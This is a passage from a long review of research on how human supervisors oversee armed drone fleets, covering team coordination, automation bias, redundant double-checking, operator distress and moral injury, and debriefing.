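In one flexible team, a participant known as Charlie assigned vehicles to four contacts that teammates had already claimed. All three of Charlie's vehicles were soon idle, while another contact still had no vehicle assigned. The team had enough vehicles and people, but nobody had an accurate picture of who was doing what.

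The second experiment tested two ways of giving 24 flexible teams better information. One turned a contact's icon white and shrank it as soon as somebody sent a vehicle to it. The other listed on screen the contacts that nobody had claimed. Without either aid, teams took an average of 292 seconds to deal with a contact. Using both cut the average by 17%, to 242 seconds, and slightly lowered the workload that teams reported. The icons greatly reduced duplicated work, but the list on its own did not. Porat and colleagues addressed a similar problem with a display that showed operators which aircraft had the best view of their target.

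These aids also cut the number of messages from about 14 per session to five or six. Reports of what people were doing or intended to do fell most, which is presumably a benefit when the message is only "I have contact 4". But routine messages can also give colleagues a chance to object. In the pairs who searched for victims, more talk was associated with fewer errors. A white icon shows that someone has claimed a contact, not that they have judged it correctly, and turning the icon white hid whether the contact was friendly or a threat. A designer of an armed system would need to keep that information visible.

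Adding members increases the number of relationships a team has to manage. Two people have one line of communication, three have three, four have six and six have 15. Gao and colleagues cite a study of six-person teams on a simulated military mission, in which teams that needed less coordination and communicated less often tended to perform better. This may mean that teams do better when members already know what the others need, and still talk when they don't. The queueing models that favour a large pool leave out the work of communicating within the team.

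### Finding victims and judging targets

Most of these teams were pairs working together for an hour or two. Whetten and colleagues used couples and friends, while most of Gao and colleagues' pairs had never met. A permanent crew would probably waste less effort, because its members would learn each other's habits. It is less clear whether they would correct each other more, because familiarity could make it easier to speak up or make them less inclined to question a colleague who is usually right.

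The participants also knew what they were looking for. Victims in the simulated building were unambiguous, and a participant who marked the wrong place could delete the mark. Even in the experiment with threats, participants identified a contact by finding a matching item in an aerial picture, and attacked it by centring crosshairs on it. They didn't have to decide whether a fishing crew, for example, was hostile, or live with having been wrong. The experiments therefore provide much less evidence about how teams share a decision to kill than about how they divide work.

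Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between how much was missed by pooled teams and by teams that divided the cameras. This casts doubt on the common assumption that pooled teams miss less because two people watch every camera. The reason may be that pooling doesn't increase how often each camera is checked. If each person looks at a new picture every two seconds, someone with 12 cameras checks each one every 24 seconds. In a pooled team, each person takes 48 seconds to get through all 24, so together the two still check each camera only once every 24 seconds on average.

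Showing everyone the whole fleet therefore lets supervisors check each other's judgments but gives them no extra time to do it. If the three supervisors want two people to judge every hostile label, they have to assign someone the second check and give that person fewer aircraft to watch.

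## Experiments on people checking automation together

A second check takes a supervisor's time, so it is worthwhile only if the second person catches errors the first one misses. Researchers have tested whether this happens with simulated cockpits, chemical plants and X-ray images. The second person often added much less than one would expect from simple arithmetic, and sometimes nothing. Pairs did clearly better in some experiments where each person examined everything separately.

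### The arithmetic of a second check

If two supervisors each miss 20% of the software's errors and their misses are independent, the pair misses only 4% (20% of 20%). But misses are rarely independent, because some errors are hard for anyone to see.

If m is the share of errors each person misses and r is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if both people always miss the same errors), the share that both miss is:

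m² + r × m(1 − m)

If each person misses 20% (m) and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5, the pair misses 4% plus 8%, or 12%. If r is 1, the pair misses 20%, the same as one person.

Sharing a task may also make each person less careful. If each person's detection rate drops from 80% to 60%, two independent checkers find 84% of errors, only slightly more than the 80% that one person finds alone. If their misses also have a correlation of 0.5, they find only 72%, fewer than one person working alone.

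*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) cites a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, which assumes that each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. For example, if one person finds 80% of errors and each extra person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two or three people find about 88%, four find 82% and five find 67%. Experiments are needed to measure how much people actually reduce their effort.

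### Automation bias in two-person crews

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem that the automation doesn't report, such as an armed boat the software didn't flag. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong automated instruction, such as a request to attack a fishing boat mislabelled as hostile.

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that alerted them to events and recommended a response. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the aid's six wrong recommendations, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges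 were always accurate and the aid was not. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 89 compared with 84.

Skitka then compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped monitor the flight while solving multiplication problems, which represented a co-pilot's other duties. Crews averaged 1.9 omission errors and 3.3 commission errors, each out of a possible six, and pairs did not differ significantly from individuals. If partners had missed events independently, a pair would have made only about 0.6 omission errors. An experiment with 48 crews of each size should have detected a difference that large.

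Telling crews that they must verify everything the aid recommended did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each recommendation. Training that explained automation bias cut commission errors to 2.6, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors. This is probably because a recommendation prompts a trained person to check it, whereas nothing prompts a check when the aid misses an event. Skitka, Mosier and others published the experiment in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*.

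The participants were students with little practice, and the multiplication problems may have kept the second person too busy to help. In a parallel NASA experiment, two-person crews of professional pilots also showed automation bias, but no pilots worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether the second pilot made a difference. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey also point out that Skitka and colleagues did not measure how often each person checked the instruments. The partners may have relied on each other, or both may have relied on the aid.

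### Sharing the watch

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have since measured checking directly. In their simulated chemical plant, software diagnoses the state of a reaction chamber and proposes an action. To verify the diagnosis, participants have to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure, while doing two other jobs. In experiments from 2007 and 2013, people who believed that a partner was monitoring the same automation checked it less often than people working alone, and were more likely to miss failures. But people working alone checked nearly everything, so there was little room for a pair to do better.

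Cymek, Jahn and Manzey repeated the test in 2016 with 36 participants and 144 diagnoses. People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average (78%), and people with a partner checked 85 (59%). Together, the two members of a pair checked 125 different diagnoses (87%), not significantly more than a person working alone. These shares are close to the hypothetical case in which a fall from 80% to 60% leaves a pair finding 84%. If both members had checked as often as people working alone, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137. The sample was small enough to miss a modest benefit from pairing, but the gap in individual checking widened over the 48-minute session, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less.

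Social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone, can be stronger in larger groups. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested whether people who share monitoring do it better when they expect individual feedback. In two experiments, people who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's performance to count found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even their combined results were no better than one person's. Others who also had partners but expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals. The feedback was to come after the experiment, so the benefit must have come from expecting it.

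A general demand for accountability may not have the same effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made airline pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

### One check after another

In the monitoring experiments, both people watched at the same time, and either could leave a check to the other. A crew can instead have a second person re-examine everything the first has examined. Cymek and Manzey studied this in 2022 with quality control in a simulated chemical plant, where participants again had other jobs to do. When the second person couldn't see the first person's findings, neither made less effort. When the findings were visible and nearly always right, the second person checked much less and missed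 more defects. The pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) repeated the comparison without the other jobs. Participants searched 320 blurred images resembling mammograms for the letter E, ignoring the letter F. A tenth of the images contained an E. People who worked alone found 40% of these targets, while pairs who couldn't see each other's findings found 71%. Two people working independently at the solo rate would have found about 64% between them.

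The pairs also raised more false alarms, three per 320 images compared with 1.6 for individuals. Both rates are low. Searching twice gives people more chances to see things that aren't there.

In a further experiment, people who searched second saw marks that they believed came from a partner but that Cymek had placed. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the images and absent from the last quarter. People who searched second spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for people who searched first. When the marks stopped, they found 34% of the targets, about the same as people working alone. The combined results of people in the two positions covered 67% of the targets in that last quarter.

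Cymek calculated the pairs' scores by combining the results of people whose computers weren't connected. In the last quarter, nobody had any marks to follow, so the two searches were separate. The scores therefore measure what two full searches can find, but not how well a real pair does when one member sees and trusts the other's mistakes.

Cymek suggests that having other tasks may explain why people reduced their effort so much more in the 2022 study. Fleet supervisors have other tasks too, so that study is probably the better guide to how they would behave. People's experience of a partner's reliability also affects how carefully they check. In an earlier document-checking study that Cymek reviews, people checked less carefully after a highly reliable colleague, but not after a less reliable one.

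McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the studies. Cymek's later results show that a second person can help, at least in a laboratory where people do little but search.

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to look for misrouted trains for 32 minutes. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked collaboratively. This seems to conflict with the search experiments in which pairs who talked more made fewer errors. Perhaps talking helps when both people have made their own observations, but does harm when one relies on the other's opinion instead.

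In the illustrative control room, the supervisor who is unsure about the boat asks the other two what they see. This is better than asking "That's hostile, isn't it?", which suggests an answer.

### When the first checker is a machine

A supervisor who reviews software labels always checks second and can usually see the software's answer. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied this arrangement with 42 students who looked for defects on images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly marked the defects. Every defect was marked in the first three quarters of the session, but five were left unmarked in the last quarter. Students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, while those working alone found 4.2.

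Both groups uncovered almost the entire surface of the boards, spent similar amounts of time on them, and reported similar effort and responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with the robot looked at the boards without paying full attention. If so, a log of how long supervisors examined each target would not show whether they had paid attention. The result was only just statistically significant, and the test seems to have counted only a difference in the expected direction, so the experiment needs repeating with more people.

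The robot still helped. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, and if the students left its correct marks alone, they and the robot together missed fewer than two. Students working alone missed about a fifth of all defects. However, because the students paid less attention when working with the robot, they failed to catch 1.7 of its five misses, compared with the 0.8 they would have left at the detection rate of students working alone. Working with good software can therefore reduce total errors while making people worse at catching the ones the software misses.

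The experiment tested only defects that the robot had missed. Labelling a fishing boat as hostile is a wrong mark rather than a missed one, so Skitka's commission errors are closer to that problem. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use "algorithmic loafing" to mean following a machine's recommendations without engaging with them, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*.

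A force could try to save a post by replacing the second person who checks labels with a second program. The program could check every label without getting bored. But if both programs learned from similar pictures, they might make the same mistakes, so the remaining supervisor couldn't safely rely on their agreement. People may also feel less observed by a machine. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants tended to report the least effort when working with a robot, although they produced about as much as they did alone or with a human partner.

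These were short sessions with students who knew researchers were studying them. Onnasch says in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* that motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. The researchers want to test this with skilled workers in real workplaces.

### Nuclear plants and hospitals

Some industries have required second checks for decades. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) takes several definitions from the US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009). In peer checking, two people stand together before and during an action and agree that it is the right action on the right component. In independent verification, a second person confirms the result, separated from the original action by time and distance.

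Neither peer checking nor independent verification would be enough for a missile strike. Peer checking happens early enough to prevent the strike, but the person about to act can influence the checker. Independent verification avoids that influence but usually comes after the action. That works for a valve, which someone can reset, but a strike needs an independent judgement beforehand.

Watson and Sides reviewed checking at a British nuclear operator, where many human failures involved the checks. Checks had become habitual, and staff paid less attention because they believed someone else would spot any mistakes. People checking the work of someone senior might keep their concerns to themselves. Watson and Sides found no evidence on how effective these kinds of check were. A doctoral project described in the University of Aberdeen's *Operational checks* aims to help fill that gap.

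Hospitals often require two people to check high-risk medicines. In an example from ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, a pharmacist calculates a chemotherapy dose and prepares the syringe. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the original order without knowing the pharmacist's result, and compares the two.

The evidence that double-checking works in practice is weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviews 13 studies, of which only three were of good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another showed no link, and the third measured only how often staff carried out the check. In the studies that reported this rate, staff double-checked 52% to 97% of doses. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

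Staff may also carry out a required double-check without checking independently. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* (2024), an article by the consultancy Human Reliability, cites a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues in which staff carried out over 90% of required double-checks, but only 1% were truly independent. If that is typical, hospital studies provide little evidence of how well independent checks would work, because staff rarely make them. An armed force that counted two signatures per strike could have the same problem. Assessors who follow a Department of Energy (2014) handbook have to confirm that certain verifications are "truly performed independently", which is harder than counting signatures.

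### What a useful check needs

The second supervisor should judge the target before learning what the first one decided, and ideally before seeing the software's label. Cymek and Manzey's results and the railway experiment support keeping the supervisors' judgements separate. Those experiments did not test hiding the software's label, but doing so addresses the same problem. The supervisors can compare answers and discuss any disagreement afterwards.

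Double-checking takes less time if the crew reserves it for the most important decisions. In the illustrative room, double-checking every request would cut the time three supervisors have for each judgement from 30 seconds to 15. If one request in ten involves a hostile label and only those need two judgements, the supervisors would still have about 27 seconds for each. A hard judgement would need far longer than that, but the crew would be more likely to find the time than if it double-checked everything.

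Separate judgements can still be wrong for the same reason. If both supervisors look at the same grainy picture, their mistakes will be more correlated, so the second should have different information where possible, such as a view from another aircraft or a record of where the boat has been. None of these experiments compared pairs with different information to pairs with the same information, so the case for doing this rests mainly on the arithmetic. More information also helps only if people use it. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed wrong instructions.

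Each supervisor also needs feedback on their own judgements, separate from the crew's results. This is hard to provide in combat, where nobody may ever learn whether a target was hostile. Cymek describes a partial answer from airports, which insert images of fake threats into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine. A force could similarly insert recorded pictures of harmless boats with false hostile labels and tell each supervisor how many of the false labels they caught. It would have to make sure that no real weapon could act on a test image. Mixing real and simulated objects can also be awkward, as in the OFFSET trials, where a commander had to pick simulated drones out from real ones by hand.

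The test images would also show how often two supervisors make the same mistake. A commander could then calculate how much the second check adds, instead of assuming that the two supervisors' mistakes are independent.

Finally, the second supervisor must have the authority to stop the action. Junior staff may defer to a senior colleague even when they have noticed a mistake. Airlines faced this kind of problem and, after a series of accidents blamed on crews, developed crew resource management, which trains people to make full use of a team. Shively, Lachter and colleagues explain that it is meant to ensure that pilots ask for their teammates' opinions.

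If either supervisor can stop a strike, more justified strikes will be stopped too. If each wrongly objects to 10% of correct hostile labels and their mistakes are independent, at least one will object to 19% of them. Commanders may find that hard to accept when they think they are under attack, so they need to decide beforehand how to resolve an objection and who, if anyone, can override it.

The procedure should also require both supervisors to explicitly approve the strike. If they can only veto it, the strike will go ahead when each assumes that the other is checking and does nothing.

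## Surveys and clinical studies of isolation and distress

Requiring two supervisors to approve every strike means that a second person has to live with the decision. Most of what researchers know about the effects of such work comes from surveys of US Air Force drone crews. These crews report a lot of exhaustion, a fair amount of distress and relatively little post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which someone relives a traumatic event, avoids reminders of it and stays on edge for more than a month.

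The research is fairly young. *Stress among UAV operators* (2014) reports that a search of a psychology database found only one published experiment on stress in drone pilots, although newspapers were already covering the subject regularly.

### Distress among Reaper and Predator crews

*Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) compares two surveys of Predator and Reaper crews. Pilots, sensor operators and mission intelligence coordinators filled in a questionnaire about distress over the past week, such as worry, anger and trouble getting along with people. They also completed a checklist of 17 PTSD symptoms. The table shows who replied and how many scored above the cut-off on each measure.

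| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 670 | 1,094 |
| Estimated response rate | 39% | 49% |
| Worked evening or night shifts | 43% | 82% |
| Worked more than 50 hours a week | 35% | 39% |
| High distress | About 20% | 10.7% |
| High PTSD score | 5% | 1.6% |

For comparison, 2% of non-combat personnel at the same base had high PTSD scores in 2010, and estimates for soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan ranged from 12% to 17%.

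Chappelle and colleagues suggest that changes the Air Force made after 2010, including more predictable shifts in some units, may have helped reduce distress. But the two surveys are hard to compare. Researchers took paper forms to squadrons in 2010, while people answered online in 2012. The share of respondents on evening or night shifts also nearly doubled, and people on those shifts were more likely to be distressed in 2012, so distress should have risen, other things being equal. Either other improvements outweighed the effect of the shifts, or the surveys reached different kinds of people.

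In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (2014), Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues examined 1,084 replies that seem to come from nearly the same people as the 2012 survey. They counted everyone with the pattern of symptoms that a PTSD diagnosis requires, even if the total score was moderate, and found 47 people (4.3%).

About half of the operators didn't reply. If nonrespondents had these symptoms twice as often as respondents, the true share would be about 6.5%, and if half as often, about 3%. A checklist also can't establish a diagnosis. *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators* combined the checklist with clinical interviews, and its researchers believed they were the first to do so with drone operators.

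One item on the checklist is about isolation. Of the 47 people with the full pattern of symptoms, 91% said they felt distant or cut off from other people, making it their most common symptom, compared with 14% of the rest. The first figure is partly circular, because feeling cut off is one of the symptoms that count towards the diagnosis. The answers also don't show whom people felt cut off from. Someone who works nights for months may lose touch with friends and family while getting on well with the rest of the crew.

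Burnout is more common than PTSD. Chappelle and colleagues cite a 2011 study of 296 Predator and Reaper operators in which 14% to 26% reported high exhaustion. Between 7% and 17% were highly cynical, which included doubting that their work mattered.

### What medical records add

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber used medical records instead of questionnaires. Their 2013 study in the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report* compared 709 Air Force drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. They counted new mental health diagnoses, and counselling for problems such as troubled relationships, recorded between October 2003 and the end of 2011.

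The rate was 57% higher among drone pilots, at 25.0 cases per 1,000 pilots per year compared with 15.9 for the other pilots. But the drone pilots had served longer and deployed more often, and 27% of them already had a mental health problem on record, compared with 16% of the others. After Otto and Webber allowed for these differences and for age, the gap shrank to about 10%, which could easily be due to chance.

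Otto and Webber's study is weaker evidence than is often assumed that remote combat is no harder on the mind than flying over a war zone. Only 82 of its 709 drone pilots had never deployed, and most had previously deployed as pilots of crewed aircraft. The study therefore largely compared people who had done both jobs with people who had done one. Otto and Webber acknowledge that this overlap may have hidden a real difference.

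Pilots also have good reasons to avoid a diagnosis. The Air Force immediately grounds a pilot who receives one, and typically requires six months to a year of recovery before the pilot can apply to fly again. The pilot loses flight pay in the meantime and becomes less competitive for promotion. Only three of the 709 drone pilots (0.4%) had a PTSD diagnosis, about a tenth of the share who reported the full pattern of symptoms in the anonymous survey. Some of that gap reflects the difference between symptoms and a diagnosis, but some of it is probably due to pilots hiding their symptoms.

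The records also cover only pilots. Later Air Force records show that pilots of drones and crewed aircraft both had fewer mental health diagnoses than other personnel, while sensor operators, who work the camera, and other non-pilot drone crew had about as many diagnoses as other personnel and more PTSD. Figures for pilots alone may therefore understate the risk to sensor operators.

### Long hours or killing?

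When Chappelle and colleagues asked crews for their main sources of stress, crews in both years mostly named understaffing, long hours and rotating shifts. Some described cancelled leave and 12-hour shifts four days in a row. Taking part in strikes was not among the top answers.

In 2012, people were more likely to report high distress if they worked more than 50 hours a week, worked evenings or nights, or had been in the job for more than two years. Chappelle and colleagues say each of these made high distress about twice as likely, but their confidence intervals suggest the odds were closer to 1.6 times as high for long hours and for time in the job. Those two factors also predicted symptoms in the PTSD analysis, but only weakly (R² was 0.03, where 1 is perfect prediction).

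Otto and Webber cite a survey in which 19.5% of 600 Predator and Reaper crew members reported high emotional exhaustion. Among 264 people who worked on the Global Hawk, which is unarmed, the share was 33%. Firing missiles can't explain the higher rate among Global Hawk crews. About a third of the operators without the full pattern of PTSD symptoms had trouble sleeping, as one would expect of people who keep changing shifts.

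Asking people for their main sources of stress is a poor way to measure the effect of killing. A staff shortage affects operators every week, while a strike that kills a child may happen once in a career but do more lasting damage. The effects of long hours are also hard to separate from those of exposure to death, because someone who spends more time at the screen is likely to see more deaths. The 2012 survey didn't ask which traumatic events people had witnessed.

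Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019), in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, studied 715 operators who had all seen at least one traumatic event in real time. Of these, 44 (6.15%) met the symptom criteria for PTSD. Operators were more likely to meet them if they worked more than 50 hours a week, were aged 31 to 40, or had been involved in more events in which bystanders were killed. Long hours and bystander deaths therefore both seem to matter, although 44 cases are too few to say how much each contributes. Cause could also run the other way, if people who are already distressed dwell more on the deaths they have seen.

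The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019) reports that a sense of shared responsibility for a bystander's death also predicted PTSD symptoms. The comparison was probably with operators who felt no responsibility at all, so the finding does not necessarily contradict advocates of teams, who argue that sharing a decision makes it easier to bear, as it seemed to in the lottery experiments by El Zein and Bahrami. To find out whether sharing helps, researchers would have to compare people who felt they shared responsibility for a death with people who felt they bore it alone.

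A smaller crew could mean that each person works more hours and takes part in more deaths. Suppose the illustrative fleet of 24 aircraft carries out 12 strikes a year, always with the same people on watch. A lone supervisor would approve all 12. Three supervisors would approve an average of four each if every strike needed one approval, or eight each if every strike needed two. Peer checking therefore involves more people in each death, but each of them takes part in fewer deaths than a lone supervisor would.

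### Other countries and other jobs

*Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* (2019) found no probable cases of PTSD among British drone operators, and no higher risk of mental health problems than in other groups in the British forces. Yet 30% had milder post-traumatic symptoms that were likely to interfere with their work, 20% had moderate symptoms of depression and 10% had moderate or severe anxiety. 70% said psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning, which a commander who looked only at diagnoses would overlook. That figure is the more worrying one for oversight, because a supervisor can miss a wrong label without being ill.

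Intelligence analysts watch much of the same video as operators but do not fly the aircraft. Tennies (2019) writes in the *Air & Space Power Journal* that almost a quarter of analysts supporting remote operations suffer "mental health injuries", a looser category than PTSD. Some reported insomnia, depression or nightmares up to three years after leaving the military.

Some drone operators deploy and live alongside their unit instead of going home after each shift. They avoid the abrupt switch between combat and family life that many American crews describe, but they are away from their families for months. *Mental Health in Australian Defence Force Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operators in Afghanistan* (Wallace, Moss and colleagues, 2021) compared screening results for Australian drone operators with those for other Australians deployed to the Middle East.

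The American, British and Australian findings may not apply well to Ukraine, where many operators work close to the front and the enemy hunts them. Sharing the danger with the soldiers they support may protect them from some kinds of guilt, but it also exposes them to the fear and loss that cause PTSD in other soldiers.

Recent research has not closed these gaps. *Pandemic concerns, occupational stressors, burnout, and psychological distress* (2025) tests a model in which worries about COVID-19, stress at work and burnout lead to distress among US Air Force drone personnel. It extends earlier work on long hours and burnout, but it covers mid-pandemic conditions, not the effects of newer automation.

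### Does distance protect people?

One view is that distance and automation spare operators guilt, because they are in no physical danger, they see the target through a camera, and software may have chosen it. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of people working with drone swarms, Longo (2026) notes that some arguments for a duty to use remote and autonomous systems rely partly on this protection. According to these arguments, commanders owe it to their people to use a machine if it can kill without traumatising anyone on their own side.

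In 2004 Mary Cummings, who later ran many of the experiments on supervising several drones, used the term "moral buffer" for an interface that lets people feel less responsible for harm. In the illustrative control room, a red icon marked "hostile" and a button marked "approve" could act as one, because the supervisor doesn't have to look at the people on the boat and can feel that the software made the decision.

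A buffer of this kind makes the supervisor feel less responsible without making the people on the boat any safer. It may even put them in more danger, because people who feel less responsible tend to check less, as the Berlin monitoring experiments suggested. Commanders should therefore be wary of treating a supervisor's calm as a sign of a good interface.

Longo describes the opposite view, that remote work can make killing harder to live with. High-quality cameras can bring operators closer to the people they watch than a fighter pilot would get. Chappelle and colleagues note that operators can become attached to people they track, grieve for allied soldiers who die on screen, and feel remorse when a strike kills bystanders or friendly troops. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, a study of Israeli drone operators, describes them as physically far from combat but psychologically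 on the battlefield, and links this gap to helplessness and stress.

Operators can see someone in trouble without being able to help. They also lack the justification, which other combatants often have, that the enemy was trying to kill them. Longo, drawing on work by Enemark, calls this a loss of "moral permission".

Longo describes three further risks, based on research by Molendijk and colleagues:

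- A constant flow of information can make operators feel more in control than they are, so that they feel especially powerless when jamming or contradictory reports take it away.
- Operators may feel remorse for a death even if they followed every rule and nobody holds them responsible.
- If they come to doubt that the system's criteria are fair, they may lose trust in the organisation that told them to rely on it.

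Longo selected studies for their relevance instead of searching for them systematically, and his main interest is disaster response. His review helps explain how distance could injure an operator, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

The surveys don't settle the disagreement either, because they mostly measured PTSD and general distress. When Chappelle and colleagues began their surveys, the usual definition of PTSD required an event that caused intense fear, helplessness or horror, but moral injury may involve no fear. None of the 17 items on the PTSD checklist mentions guilt or shame. An operator tormented by one strike could report symptoms such as disturbing memories and poor sleep and still score well below the cut-off.

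*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of research on drones and PTSD, suggests that distressed operators tend to go over past decisions and worry about the consequences rather than scan their surroundings for threats. They may also have guilty dreams about footage of a strike. These symptoms fit moral injury better than traditional combat trauma, although guilt, shift work and burnout can all disturb sleep.

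Both views may be right about different ways of working. Supervisors who see 24 icons on a map have a good deal of distance from the people below, but they lose much of it when they open the video, search it for nets and crates, and check where the boat has been. Checking a target properly means looking closely at people who may be about to die, so a force that wants careful oversight has to expect it to distress supervisors and can't count on the interface to prevent that.

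### Whether automation isolates people

Automation can isolate supervisors by replacing their colleagues or by giving those who remain less reason to talk. Gao and colleagues gave three-person teams displays showing who was handling each contact, which reduced the number of messages the teams sent. The researchers did not measure whether the teams felt lonelier, but some conversations between colleagues start with a routine question that such a display makes unnecessary.

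In field studies and experiments on other kinds of work, Tang and colleagues (2023) found a link between working with AI systems and loneliness. These findings are a limited guide to control rooms, where automation could isolate supervisors more than it does office staff. Office workers can usually walk over to a colleague or go out to lunch, while a supervisor on watch can't leave 24 aircraft unattended. Drone crews may also be unable to discuss secret missions at home, so they depend more on the people at work.

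However, members of a military crew train together, share a mission and often live on the same base, which may give them closer ties than most office colleagues have. The comparison with offices also depends on the type of software. Software that keeps an aircraft level doesn't replace a conversation if the supervisor would never have discussed that task with anyone. Software that gives advice is closer to the office case, because a supervisor who might have asked a colleague "What do you see?" can read the software's confidence score instead.

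Monitoring operators' bodies to estimate their workload, as the OFFSET team did, could isolate them in another way. Longo warns that an employer could later use such data for promotion or discipline. Pilots already have reason to hide a diagnosis, and supervisors who expect the software to record signs of stress would also have reason to hide their doubts. Three supervisors could then work side by side all night without admitting to one another that they were unsure.

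### From crews to a lone supervisor

Nearly all of the evidence on drone crews comes from people who worked in crews on one aircraft at a time. Even the research on support covers people who already belong to a team. *Assessing work role strain, burnout, and job satisfaction* (2023) surveyed 905 active-duty US Air Force operators to examine whether support from teammates and leaders offsets the effects of a demanding job. It therefore addresses how much help operators get from colleagues but doesn't examine what happens to operators who have no colleagues.

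Otto and Webber suggest that social isolation at work could weaken the bonds within a unit and make PTSD more likely. Hernando Ortega, an Air Force doctor who wrote an editorial in the same issue, argues that deploying together helps create those bonds and that drone pilots miss that experience. Both arguments are plausible, but none of the three measured isolation. The claim that someone supervising a fleet alone will suffer more than a member of a crew is an inference from studies of people who did not work alone.

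There are good reasons to expect that supervising a fleet alone would increase an operator's distress. A lone supervisor would take part in every strike, with no colleague to question a doubtful label and nobody who had seen the same pictures to talk to afterwards. The supervisor would also be the obvious person to blame if the software made a mistake.

But a lone supervisor might feel less grief over each death. A Reaper crew may watch one man for days, see him with his children and then kill him. Someone supervising 24 aircraft would rarely have time to get to know a target that well. That supervisor might, however, have more doubt about whether each death was justified, which the existing questionnaires would struggle to detect.

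According to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to study PTSD, moral injury, depression, burnout and anxiety among drone operators, sensor operators and the intelligence staff who support them. Even a large study could not separate the effects of working alone from those of working too much unless researchers also recorded how many aircraft each participant supervised, how long they worked, how many deaths they saw and how many people were on watch with them.

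## Trials of peer support and structured reflection

If the three supervisors approve a strike on the small boat, a colleague who stays to talk may help them cope that night, and reviewing the recordings the next morning may help them judge the next boat. A good question before the strike might have changed their decision. People call all of this support, but something that comforts a crew may not improve its judgement. Studies have found sizeable gains from reviewing past work, but small benefits or none from most programmes meant to prevent trauma-related illness. There is much less evidence on help during a decision. Most of the research involved soldiers, sailors, emergency workers or medical staff, not drone crews.

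### Two kinds of debrief

Armed forces use the word "debrief" for two kinds of meeting. One, the performance review or after-action review, covers what the team did. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child-welfare agencies, lists the usual topics: what people expected to happen, what happened, what went well and what they could do better.

Psychological debriefing addresses how an event affected the people involved. Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, developed the best-known version in the 1980s. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* (Stileman and Jones, 2023) describes it as a meeting of colleagues that lasts one to three hours, ideally within three days of the event. A mental health professional and a trained peer help the colleagues talk about what happened and explain to them that their reactions are normal.

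The evidence for performance reviews does not show whether a commander could use one meeting to both improve performance and prevent trauma, because the main analysis of these reviews deliberately excluded stress debriefing.

### What performance reviews achieve

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) is a meta-analysis of 46 samples with 2,136 participants. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a meeting as a debrief only if people worked out lessons for themselves, discussed specific events, used more than one source of information, and met to learn rather than to judge or punish anyone. Sessions lasted 18 minutes on average. Performance improved by 0.67 standard deviations, which they describe as a 25% improvement.

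The percentage matches a change in rank, not a quarter more work or a quarter fewer mistakes. A gain of 0.67 standard deviations would move an average team from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. Excluding the three largest results lowers that to about the 71st. That is still a large gain for an 18-minute meeting, but a commander can't convert it into a number of wrong labels caught.

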